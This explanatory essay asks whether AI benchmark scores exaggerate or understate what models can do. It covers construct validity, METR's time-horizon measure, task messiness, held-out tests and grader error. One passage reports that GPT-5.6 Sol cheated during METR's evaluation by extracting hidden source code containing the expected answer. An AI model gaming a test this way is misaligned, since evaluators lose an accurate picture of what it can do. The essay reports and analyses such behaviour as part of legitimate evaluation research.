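# Do AI benchmark scores exaggerate or understate what AI can do?

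## What does a benchmark score measure, and when is it too high or too low?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and people use it to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice from the 1960s, when computer buyers compared machines on prototype tasks, to the 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored contests in speech recognition and translation with shared data and a referee for the scores. Today developers publish scores with almost every new model, and lawmakers rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 critical studies.

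Researchers disagree about whether benchmark scores exaggerate or understate what AI can do. Some say they exaggerate it, because test tasks are tidier than real work and the grading covers only part of what makes work usable. Others say they understate it, because a test usually gives the model a small budget, few attempts and no human help. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that a benchmark can do both. This follows fairly directly from how a score is produced and how people interpret it.

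### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of programming ability with 500 problems. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the problems come from large open-source projects such as matplotlib (a plotting library) and django (a web framework), and are filtered to keep only those that are well specified and that a computer can check.

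For each problem the model receives an issue, meaning a bug report or request about the project, along with a copy of the code. A language model only produces text, so the testers place it inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Inside the harness the model works as an agent: it opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and edits the code over many steps. When it stops, an automatic grader takes over. Here the grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code. If the required tests pass, the problem counts as solved, and if one of them fails the whole attempt counts for nothing. (Some of the tests are themselves faulty, which a later section takes up.)

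The score is the average over all problems. Write x = 1 for a solved problem and x = 0 for a failed one, and with N problems

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

so a model that solves 300 of the 500 gets 60%. This is a solo score, the success rate of a model working without human help.

Someone chooses every part of that procedure, and a different choice can give the same model a different score. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a preliminary round on a small practice set, in which staff choose a harness for each new model and repair failures they consider spurious before running the main test. Researchers call this effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. The grader is also a choice, and changing it changes the measurement even if the tasks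 stay the same. OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark for human experts to mark, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from a version marked by another AI model.

### Construct validity

Some of the error in a score is random. If the 500 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Adding problems would reduce this error, but it wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

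Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a ruler to show the difference between random error and bias. Each measurement of a person's height is the true height plus an error. The average of many measurements approaches the true height unless the ruler is biased, in which case it approaches the wrong number. The paper is about fairness in computer systems, but its vocabulary also applies well to AI benchmarks. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or, for a benchmark, skill at software engineering. An operationalization is the observable quantity that stands in for it, such as the share of issues solved. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree and that one has to argue for it.

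In one example, American health care programs for high-risk patients wanted to enrol the people with the greatest need for care. Their models predicted future costs instead, on the assumption that patients with greater needs cost more. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A model could predict costs very well and still miss patients who most needed care.

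Jacobs and Wallach split construct validity into seven aspects, several of which raise awkward questions about SWE-bench Verified. Content validity depends on whether fixing well-specified issues in open-source projects covers the daily work of software engineers. Discriminant validity depends on whether the score also reflects something other than skill, and a model trained on a project's published fix may succeed from memory. Predictive validity depends on whether scores predict results outside the test, such as how many patches maintainers accept.

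Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, is the easiest kind of validity to check and perhaps the easiest to be misled by. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measures with a shared flaw will agree with each other. For example, two coding benchmarks that both rely on unit tests can rank models identically without measuring whether a colleague could maintain the code. The same questions apply when a model does the grading, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to examine language models as judges.

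Raji and colleagues applied this idea to AI benchmarks. They define a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparison, and construct validity as how well that combination represents the task. They criticised the use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as measures of general visual and linguistic ability. They argue that a dataset cannot represent a general ability, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. They compare such a dataset to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

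Raji and colleagues accept using a speech-recognition test to judge speech recognition, but they object when people use a test to support broader claims than it can. They also complain that benchmark builders collect convenient tasks that nobody needs done. That complaint doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified, because people wanted its bugs fixed. The objection to broad claims still applies, since a score of 60% shows that a model solved 60% of these issues but doesn't show that it can do 60% of a programmer's job.

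### Four targets and an invented example

If validity belongs to a test together with a claim, then calling a score too high or too low makes sense only once someone has named what it is supposed to indicate. Four targets come up again and again in this debate:

- **Work accepted as it stands:** how often a client or maintainer would take the model's result without changing it.
- **Best achievable performance:** what the model can do with a large budget, good tools and repeated attempts.
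- **What a person gets done with the model:** the output when someone chooses, splits, corrects or finishes the work.
- **Economic value:** what the results are worth, less what it cost to get them.

In this invented example, a model working alone attempts 100 programming tasks once each and passes the automatic grader on 60. A customer would use 30 of the results unchanged. With ten attempts at each task, the model solves 85 at least once. An expert working with the model finishes 90 and would have finished 70 alone.

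| Target | Figure in the example | The score of 60 is |
|---|---|---|
| Work accepted as it stands | 30 | 30 too high |
| Best achievable performance | 85 | 25 too low |
| What the expert gets done with the model | 90 | 30 too low |
| Economic value | unknown without prices and costs | not comparable |

Half the score is a better estimate for a manager who plans to ship the model's output without review. For someone worried about what a determined user could get out of the model, a higher figure of 85 is better, although a task solved once in ten attempts helps only a user who can tell which attempt succeeded.

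The 90 needs care, because most of it is the expert's own doing. Two formulas separate the contributions. Let J be the joint result, H the result of the person alone and M the result of the model alone. Uplift is what the person gains from having the model:

U = J − H = 90 − 70 = 20

Synergy is what the pair gains over the better of its two members:

S = J − max(H, M) = 90 − max(70, 60) = 20

So the model that scores 60% adds 20 tasks to this expert's output. Counting all 60 as the model's contribution would overrate it threefold. The model is still worth having despite its 40 failures, because the expert now leaves 10 tasks unfinished instead of 30.

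Uplift and synergy are equal here only because the expert alone beats the model alone. If the model alone had scored 95, uplift would still be 20, but synergy would be 90 − 95 = −5, meaning the model would have done better without the expert. Synergy also depends on how generously M is tested. With ten attempts and a reliable way to pick the right one, M rises from 60 to 85 and synergy drops to 5, while uplift stays the same. J, H and M must also be scored by the same standard. If a task counts as finished only when the customer can use the result, M in this example is 30, not 60.

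The table doesn't measure economic value because a count of tasks doesn't show what each task is worth. The 10 tasks that nobody finished may be the ones the customer cared about. METR has tried to measure something closer to value with its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money, with the agent cheaper below it and the human cheaper above it.

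METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR regards this figure as very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 delivered real speedups of about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. Because this was a single project that people had already heavily optimised, the results are weak evidence of value elsewhere. They do show that estimating value requires information that a success rate leaves out, such as the cost of human labour and the amount spent on each AI run.

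### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on easy and hard benchmarks also can't be compared directly, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they approach 100%. METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, avoids these problems by measuring a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take a second or so to projects of around 30 hours.

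METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. METR estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

Next the model attempts each task, about eight times in the original study, and each run counts as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

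p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, suppose h is 60 minutes, β is 1 and the logarithm is base 2. The model would then succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 27% of two-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon, as a later section shows.

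A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can run unattended for two hours. METR observes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

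METR's human times also come from professionals who had never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues tried the same comparison on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be doing work that would take an insider much less than two hours. Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, probably lowers the average human time, because it excludes the people who struggled longest, but nothing suggests that this effect is nearly as large.

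The published values have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The values shift somewhat with the set of tasks. METR's explanatory notes still give around 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new task suite in January, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error.

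Those margins have become very wide at the top. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives three reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*: the suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the model already solves nearly everything. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the suite had almost none that were longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

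A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended so heavily on how the testers treated runs with cheating that the measurement was unusable.

METR has since extended the suite, publishing the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

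Some critics reject the time horizon even in the range where it works. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the human sample small and biased, and concludes that the graph tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter. Kwa and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They trust the trend more than any single model's value, because a task suite that is too easy inflates every model's horizon. That is a reasonable defence of the slope, but it doesn't justify reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's work. The time horizon is still a solo score, expressed in time, and readers still have to choose among the four targets.

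### Too high and too low at once

Kapoor and colleagues list reasons why benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because a task specified precisely enough to test is also precise enough to train on. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the result, so the training tasks come to resemble the test tasks, and sometimes the test problems leak into the training data. A model can also pick up habits that help only in an exam. Guessing at every multiple-choice question raises a model's score on a medical test, but a doctor who wants advice is better off with a model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. Real tasks are also messier than test tasks, with vague instructions and surroundings that change.

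Benchmark scores can understate what AI can do, partly because large tasks are expensive to run. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 to have an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. At $1,000 a task, running 500 tasks once would cost $500,000, so benchmark designers keep tasks small and budgets tight. Benchmarks also report average performance, but someone who wants early warning of new capabilities needs to know the best a model can do. And agents fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) or a limit on how many requests a service accepts.

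The two lists are compatible because they concern different targets. Arguments that scores exaggerate are mostly about whether test results carry over to ordinary work, while arguments that scores understate are mostly about the upper limit, meaning what an agent can do with ample resources and someone to clear obstacles. In the invented example, ordinary work was the 30 and the upper limit was the 85, and no improvement to the test could make a single score match both.

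As a remedy, Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, which are long tasks in real settings that researchers run once or a few times and judge by reading closely what the agent did. These evaluations help show the upper limit of what AI can do but, as they acknowledge, little else. One success under favourable conditions is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, and when people step in to help, the headline result can overstate what the agent did on its own.

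Whether a CAPTCHA is incidental depends on how the agent is used. They count it as incidental, which is right if a programmer is sitting beside the agent and can click through the puzzle in five seconds. But if a company wants the agent to work overnight with nobody watching, the CAPTCHA stops the job, and the benchmark should count that as a failure.

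## How much harder is real work than the tidy tasks in a benchmark?

Benchmark designers remove much bigger obstacles than a CAPTCHA. For example, a company's accountant might write to a programmer that "the March numbers look off again". The fix might be one line of code, but the programmer first has to find out which numbers she means, which of three spreadsheets she was looking at, and what happened last time. The accountant wants the report to match the bank statement, the sales manager wants it to match his dashboard, and it can't match both. The figures also change from hour to hour as new orders arrive. If the programmer runs the wrong repair on the live database, he may permanently destroy records.

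A designer who turned this job into a benchmark task would probably keep only the one-line fix. The model would get a copy of the code and a note saying that the monthly total counts refunded orders twice, and a unit test would check the new total. The model would not have to gather context, work out an unclear goal, deal with other people, keep up with changing conditions or avoid a costly mistake. Researchers call these features of real work "messiness".

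Benchmark designers have good reasons to simplify tasks. Every model has to start from the same state, and nobody can reset a real workplace between attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of METR's time-horizon paper, note that automatic marking restricts the format of answers and leaves less room for open-ended work. They also included very few tasks in which a single mistake ruins the attempt, partly because timing humans on such tasks is more expensive. Standardisation also helps research. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who calls shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning.

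### METR's messiness ratings

METR tried to measure how much the tidiness of benchmark tasks matters. Two contractors and a researcher rated the longer tasks in its suite on 16 messiness factors, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. One factor is whether a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work. Others are whether the agent has to seek out information it couldn't know in advance, whether it lacks an easy way to check its answer, and whether a result could satisfy the written instructions and still be useless.

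The average task in the suite scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. Success was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. If length alone predicted 60% for a task of average messiness, a task of the same length with two more points of messiness would come out at about 44%. A research paper with a messiness score of 10 would lose about 54 percentage points and end up near zero, but that extrapolates well beyond the messiness of any task METR rated.

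The 8-point estimate is uncertain. METR chose the factors partly because it expected models at the time to struggle with them, so the estimate probably exaggerates the effect, and it may not apply well to later models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer. The analysis adjusts for length, but there were too few short, messy tasks to separate the effects of length and messiness cleanly.

When METR split the tasks into a tidier and a messier group, models did worse on the messier group but, more surprisingly, improved at a similar pace on both. The similar pace matters a great deal for forecasts, because a slower growth rate would delay models far more than a shorter time horizon would. Suppose mess makes a model's time horizon ten times shorter but doesn't change the growth rate. With the paper's estimated doubling time of 207 days, models would reach any given horizon on messy work about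 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years. In an example from the paper, a model with a horizon of 39 minutes is 4.8 years away from month-long tasks. Halving its horizon adds 0.6 years to the wait, while halving the growth rate adds another 4.8 years.

The similar trends are evidence against the view that models are improving only at tidy tasks. The evidence isn't very strong, because the messier group was only mildly messy, and two of the older models, from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, scored zero on it. In METR's November 2026 update, results were weaker on judgment than on coding, which also suggests that models perform worse on messy work but doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

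Tasks that people find messier also aren't always harder for models. METR took a task that involved searching folders of documents for a fact in "the AR report", scrambled the file and folder names, and told the searcher only that the answer was somewhere in the folder. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase in its instructions, it searched more broadly. This was one task and an old model, but it is a reason not to treat the messiness ratings as a universal scale of difficulty.

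METR's experiment with its own software is more directly about context. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The researchers also gave five real issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A fix that would take a maintainer ten minutes and a newcomer a hundred would be about as hard for the models as a hundred-minute task.

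For a model with a 12-hour time horizon, that range would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an insider's work. Five issues are far too few for a reliable conversion, and later models may learn an unfamiliar codebase faster.

Transcripts of failed attempts show agents acting before they have the context they need. In one of METR's tasks, the instructions pointed to a local file documenting the software interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands first and opened the file only after an error. Of 32 failures by o1 that METR examined, 16 happened because the agent gave up or submitted too early, often before it had looked at everything it needed.

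### Training for tasks that resemble the test

Kapoor and colleagues argue that tasks that can be used for testing can also be used for training, because benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need clear instructions, an environment that can be reset, and a way to check whether the attempt succeeded. Anyone who can write 100 such tasks for a benchmark can write 10,000 more for training. Harbor, a platform for running evaluations, already serves as a platform for reinforcement learning too.

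A developer can benefit from this without seeing the test questions. Training a model on the accountant's complaint about the March numbers is much harder, because no program can check whether everyone involved ended up satisfied. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that all the tasks in METR's suite were automatically scorable, which he calls "a domain where RL works best". If he is right, time horizons may be growing faster than AI's ability to do work that can't be scored automatically.

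Practising for a test can also teach the skill. People who prepare for a driving test usually become better drivers. Training inflates a score only to the extent that the gains don't carry over to other work. One way to check for this is to write new tasks of the same kind and keep them secret.

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data made by professionals, has done something like this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 83.5% on the public benchmark and 47.5% on Mercor's held-out extension. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol drops from 85.4% to 45.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 from 84.6% to 45.5%.

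If the two sets of tasks were equally difficult, familiarity of some kind would account for nearly half of each public score. But Mercor may have written harder tasks, and it has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new data. Human success rates on both sets would help settle this. So would results from a model older than Terminal-Bench, because that model could not have trained for the public version. If its score dropped just as far, the likelier explanation would be that Mercor's tasks are harder.

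### Tests that put the mess back

Since late 2025, several groups have built tests from longer and less tidy work. In October 2025, Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects from freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers judged whether a client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The agents used 2025 models, so this result is weak evidence about models available a year later.

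Mercor's *APEX–Agents* (January 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in these fields wrote tasks that require an agent to move between applications and navigate a realistic set of files. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the first eight agents, with a single-attempt success rate (pass@1) of 24.0%.

AA-Briefcase is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. An agent has to find what it needs among nearly 2,000 source files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. It then produces work such as a financial model or a board presentation. Graders check the result against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria and compare the agent's analysis and presentation with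 another model's.

When AA-Briefcase launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how much difficulty comes from scattered context. The stronger models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of checks that needed five or more files, and the gap was larger for weaker models. Since the stronger models still failed about 45% of the checks that required no searching, scattered context is only part of what makes these projects hard.

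Agents' Last Exam is a test from the University of California, Berkeley. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, the researchers wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. A contributor quoted in The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* says that more than 300 experts built the test and that it covers 55 industry domains. Some tasks need commercial design software or paid data, so the organisers also publish a ranking that leaves those tasks out. On version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, the best pass rate listed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is 45.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

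In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark in which agents must find the context they need in a simulated workplace. OpenAI's older GDPval includes that context in the prompt. One GDPx finance task, according to the business site Under30CEO, concerns a fund buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, with the relevant facts spread over some 2,000 files. The test covers eleven fields, and by default an agent has eight hours per task. The best overall score was 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters contributed to some models' low scores on cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks.

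Google DeepMind built its Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) with Artificial Analysis. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku*, a report by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes 200 tasks based on 83 occupations. Google estimates that each task would take an experienced specialist 3 to 8 hours. In one, the agent has to find doors and windows that don't match in the floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building. When the researchers took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images, it wrote scripts to extract what it could from the files. Its score on the harder criteria fell by only about 6 points, though it used 85% more input.

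| Test | Released | What the score counts | Best reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Projects at least as good as a freelancer's | 2.5% at launch | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | Tasks passed, each attempt counted separately | 24.0% at launch | *APEX–Agents* |
| AA-Briefcase | June 2026 | Tasks with every criterion met | 3% at launch | Artificial Analysis |
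| Agents' Last Exam | mid-2026 | Tasks passed in full | 45.9% on version 1.1 | Snorkel AI |
| GDPx | November 2026 | Tasks passed, averaged equally over fields | 12% | Under30CEO |
| MKA | November 2026 | Weighted share of the harder criteria met | 56.6% | Spider's Web |

These scores can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty because they measure different things. Claude Fable 5.2's 56.6% on MKA is the average share of requirements met, while the 3% on AA-Briefcase is the share of tasks completed flawlessly. A model could earn both scores on the same set of projects.

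Several of the organisations involved, including Mercor, Scale AI and Snorkel AI, sell data for training AI models, and 14 specialist data partners provided the tasks for GDPx. Such companies benefit from low scores, which suggest that developers still need more training data. Google DeepMind has the opposite interest because it makes Gemini, although its model came second on MKA. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them. AA-Briefcase and MKA keep their scored tasks private to prevent training on them and publish only separate examples, so readers have to trust that the hidden criteria are reasonable.

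### What an all-or-nothing score leaves out

Suppose a task has n independent criteria and a model meets each one with probability q. The chance of meeting them all is

P = qⁿ

With 20 criteria and q = 0.9, P is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A model that meets 18 of the 20 criteria on average would therefore fail about 88% of its tasks. The best score on GDPx is also 12%, but it doesn't follow that the leading model meets 90% of the requirements there.

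The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they cluster. Some tasks are easy throughout, while on others an early misunderstanding makes all the later steps wrong. In an extreme case, a model with a 12% pass rate could get nothing right on the tasks it fails. Partial scores are needed, along with the pass rate, to tell whether failures are independent or clustered.

Some tests publish both. On Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. If every passed task earned full marks, the average for the failed tasks was

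(77.4 − 45.9) / (100 − 45.9) ≈ 58%

Google's benchmark for Android programming shows an even larger gap. In the September 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra solves 28.0% of 30 tasks, but its completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, is 82.2%. By the same calculation, its failed runs were about 75% complete on average. The strict score does leave out a lot of nearly finished work in these two cases.

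Strict scoring leaves out less partial progress on AA-Briefcase. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. A more generous rule would raise the 3% considerably, but no model came close to finishing those 31 tasks.

A partial score is also not the same as a share of useful work. In *GeneBench-Pro*, an OpenAI test with 129 problems in biological data analysis, models often complete much of the analysis and even notice warning signs in the data, but then fail to act on them and choose the wrong statistical method. Most of the steps may be correct, but the conclusion is still wrong, which matters much more to a client than a missing chart title.

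A good scoring rule would reflect that difference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one attempt for legal work, where any serious invented statement reduces the whole task's score to zero. A law firm would probably agree with this rule, though it is harsh. An all-or-nothing score is reasonable for work that will be accepted as it stands, as long as the client would insist on every criterion. A partial score is more informative for someone who intends to finish the job, although that person also has to find the mistakes.

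Tidy tests can use all-or-nothing marking too. On Terminal-Bench 2, an agent has to pass every unit test to earn any credit for a task, according to Vals AI, another company that tests models. Models score above 80% on the closely related version 2.1, so the marking rule alone can't explain why they score 12% on GDPx. Much of the gap must come from the number of requirements and the difficulty of each one.

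Strict rules also magnify grading errors. On MKA, an AI grader agreed with human specialists on 96.2% of individual judgments in a check of 50 tasks. If the grader wrongly rejected 3.8% of correctly met criteria, with each error independent of the others, a flawless project with 20 criteria would receive a perfect mark only 46% of the time. Because MKA averages over criteria, a single error lowers the score only slightly. Under a rule that requires every criterion to be met, the same error would fail the whole task.

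### How would people score?

How poor a score of 12% is depends on what a competent professional would score, which may be less than 100%. Artificial Analysis gave no human score when it launched AA-Briefcase, and Google's estimate of 3 to 8 hours for an MKA task covers how long a specialist would take, not how many criteria the specialist would meet. The Remote Labor Index is better in this respect because its standard is work that a freelancer actually produced. But that freelancer's work meets the standard by definition, and a second freelancer might not match it.

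Skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks in METR's suite. Most of these tasks had the same pass mark for people and models. The 51% probably understates what the professionals could do, because METR encouraged them to abandon tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. Still, it would be odd to judge a model's 40% on such tasks as if people scored 100%.

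Professionals also rarely work under the conditions of these tests. A junior banker can ask what a client meant, show a draft to a colleague and correct it the next morning. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people the same files and only one submission, or let the models ask questions and revise. The first approach would show how demanding the rubric is, and the second would be closer to how offices work.

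### How quickly the scores have risen

Low scores on messy tests have not lasted long. The best result on Agents' Last Exam went from 24.0% at launch to 45.9% on version 1.1 within months. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, so part of the rise could come from the change of version. *GeneBench-Pro* allows a cleaner comparison because it gives each model the same problems. The pass rate is 8.9% for GPT-5.4, 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

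AA-Briefcase now ranks models by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that mainly reflects how a model's work compares with that of other models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, at 1811 and Claude Opus 5, released in July, at 1653. In ordinary Elo terms, a lead of 158 points means winning about 71% of direct comparisons, though this rating also includes the rubric results. The gap shows clear improvement over two months, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the newer model completes without a mistake, and even a top-ranked model can produce work that a client would send back.

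These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are improving only on tidy tasks, but they could still overstate progress in actual offices. Once someone has written a rubric for a messy project, an AI grader can use it to score thousands of practice attempts, so developers can train on such projects just as they trained on coding problems. APEX-Agents is already open source, and companies that build such tests also sell similar tasks for training. Better evidence would come from jobs that nobody designed as a test, where the client decides whether to accept the result.

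## Does passing an automatic grader mean the work is good, and does failing mean it is bad?

In open-source software, the closest equivalent to a client is the maintainer, who decides which changes go into a project. Contributors submit each change as a pull request, and the maintainer either merges it or asks for more work. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects but grades solutions with unit tests instead of a maintainer's judgment. These tests can accept bad work, which is a false pass, or reject good work, which is a false failure.

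Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and does good work on exactly 50 of them. Its score depends on the grader's mistakes:

| Grader's mistakes | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 false passes | 50 | 20 | 70% |
| 20 false failures | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 20 of each | 30 | 20 | 50% |

With 20 mistakes of each kind, the score comes out right by luck, although the grader has misjudged 40 of the 100 results.

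More generally, let g be the share of attempts that are good, f the share of good work that the grader rejects, and p the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

score = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)p

Equal error rates don't cancel out unless half the work is good. Suppose a grader fails 5% of good work and passes 5% of bad work. A model that does good work on 12% of tasks then scores 15.8%, while a model that does good work on 90% scores 86%. The errors raise the weaker model's score because most of its work is bad, and lower the stronger model's because most of its work is good. False failures should therefore matter most on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

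Whether a grader's verdict is right depends on what counts as good work. A patch can fix a bug and still be so badly written that the maintainer rejects it. Passing that patch is correct if the standard is a working program, but it is a false pass if the standard is code the project would accept. Researchers have used both standards to check automatic graders, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

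### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* describes a small first attempt to compare the two standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude's code then had to pass hidden tests written by the human author of the same change.

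The AI agent passed the automated tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged whether the project could merge each one without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

Only one of those four had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other flaws such as verbose or brittle code. Problems outside the core function were about as common in attempts that passed the automatic tests as in attempts that failed them. Passing therefore seemed to be a very weak sign of quality in the rest of the work, though four attempts are too few to be sure.

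METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each result mergeable. For the attempts that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. These estimates were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. If they are close, the attempts that passed the unit tests were on average about two-thirds done, so scoring them as finished overstates what the AI achieved, and scoring them as failures because they can't yet be merged understates it.

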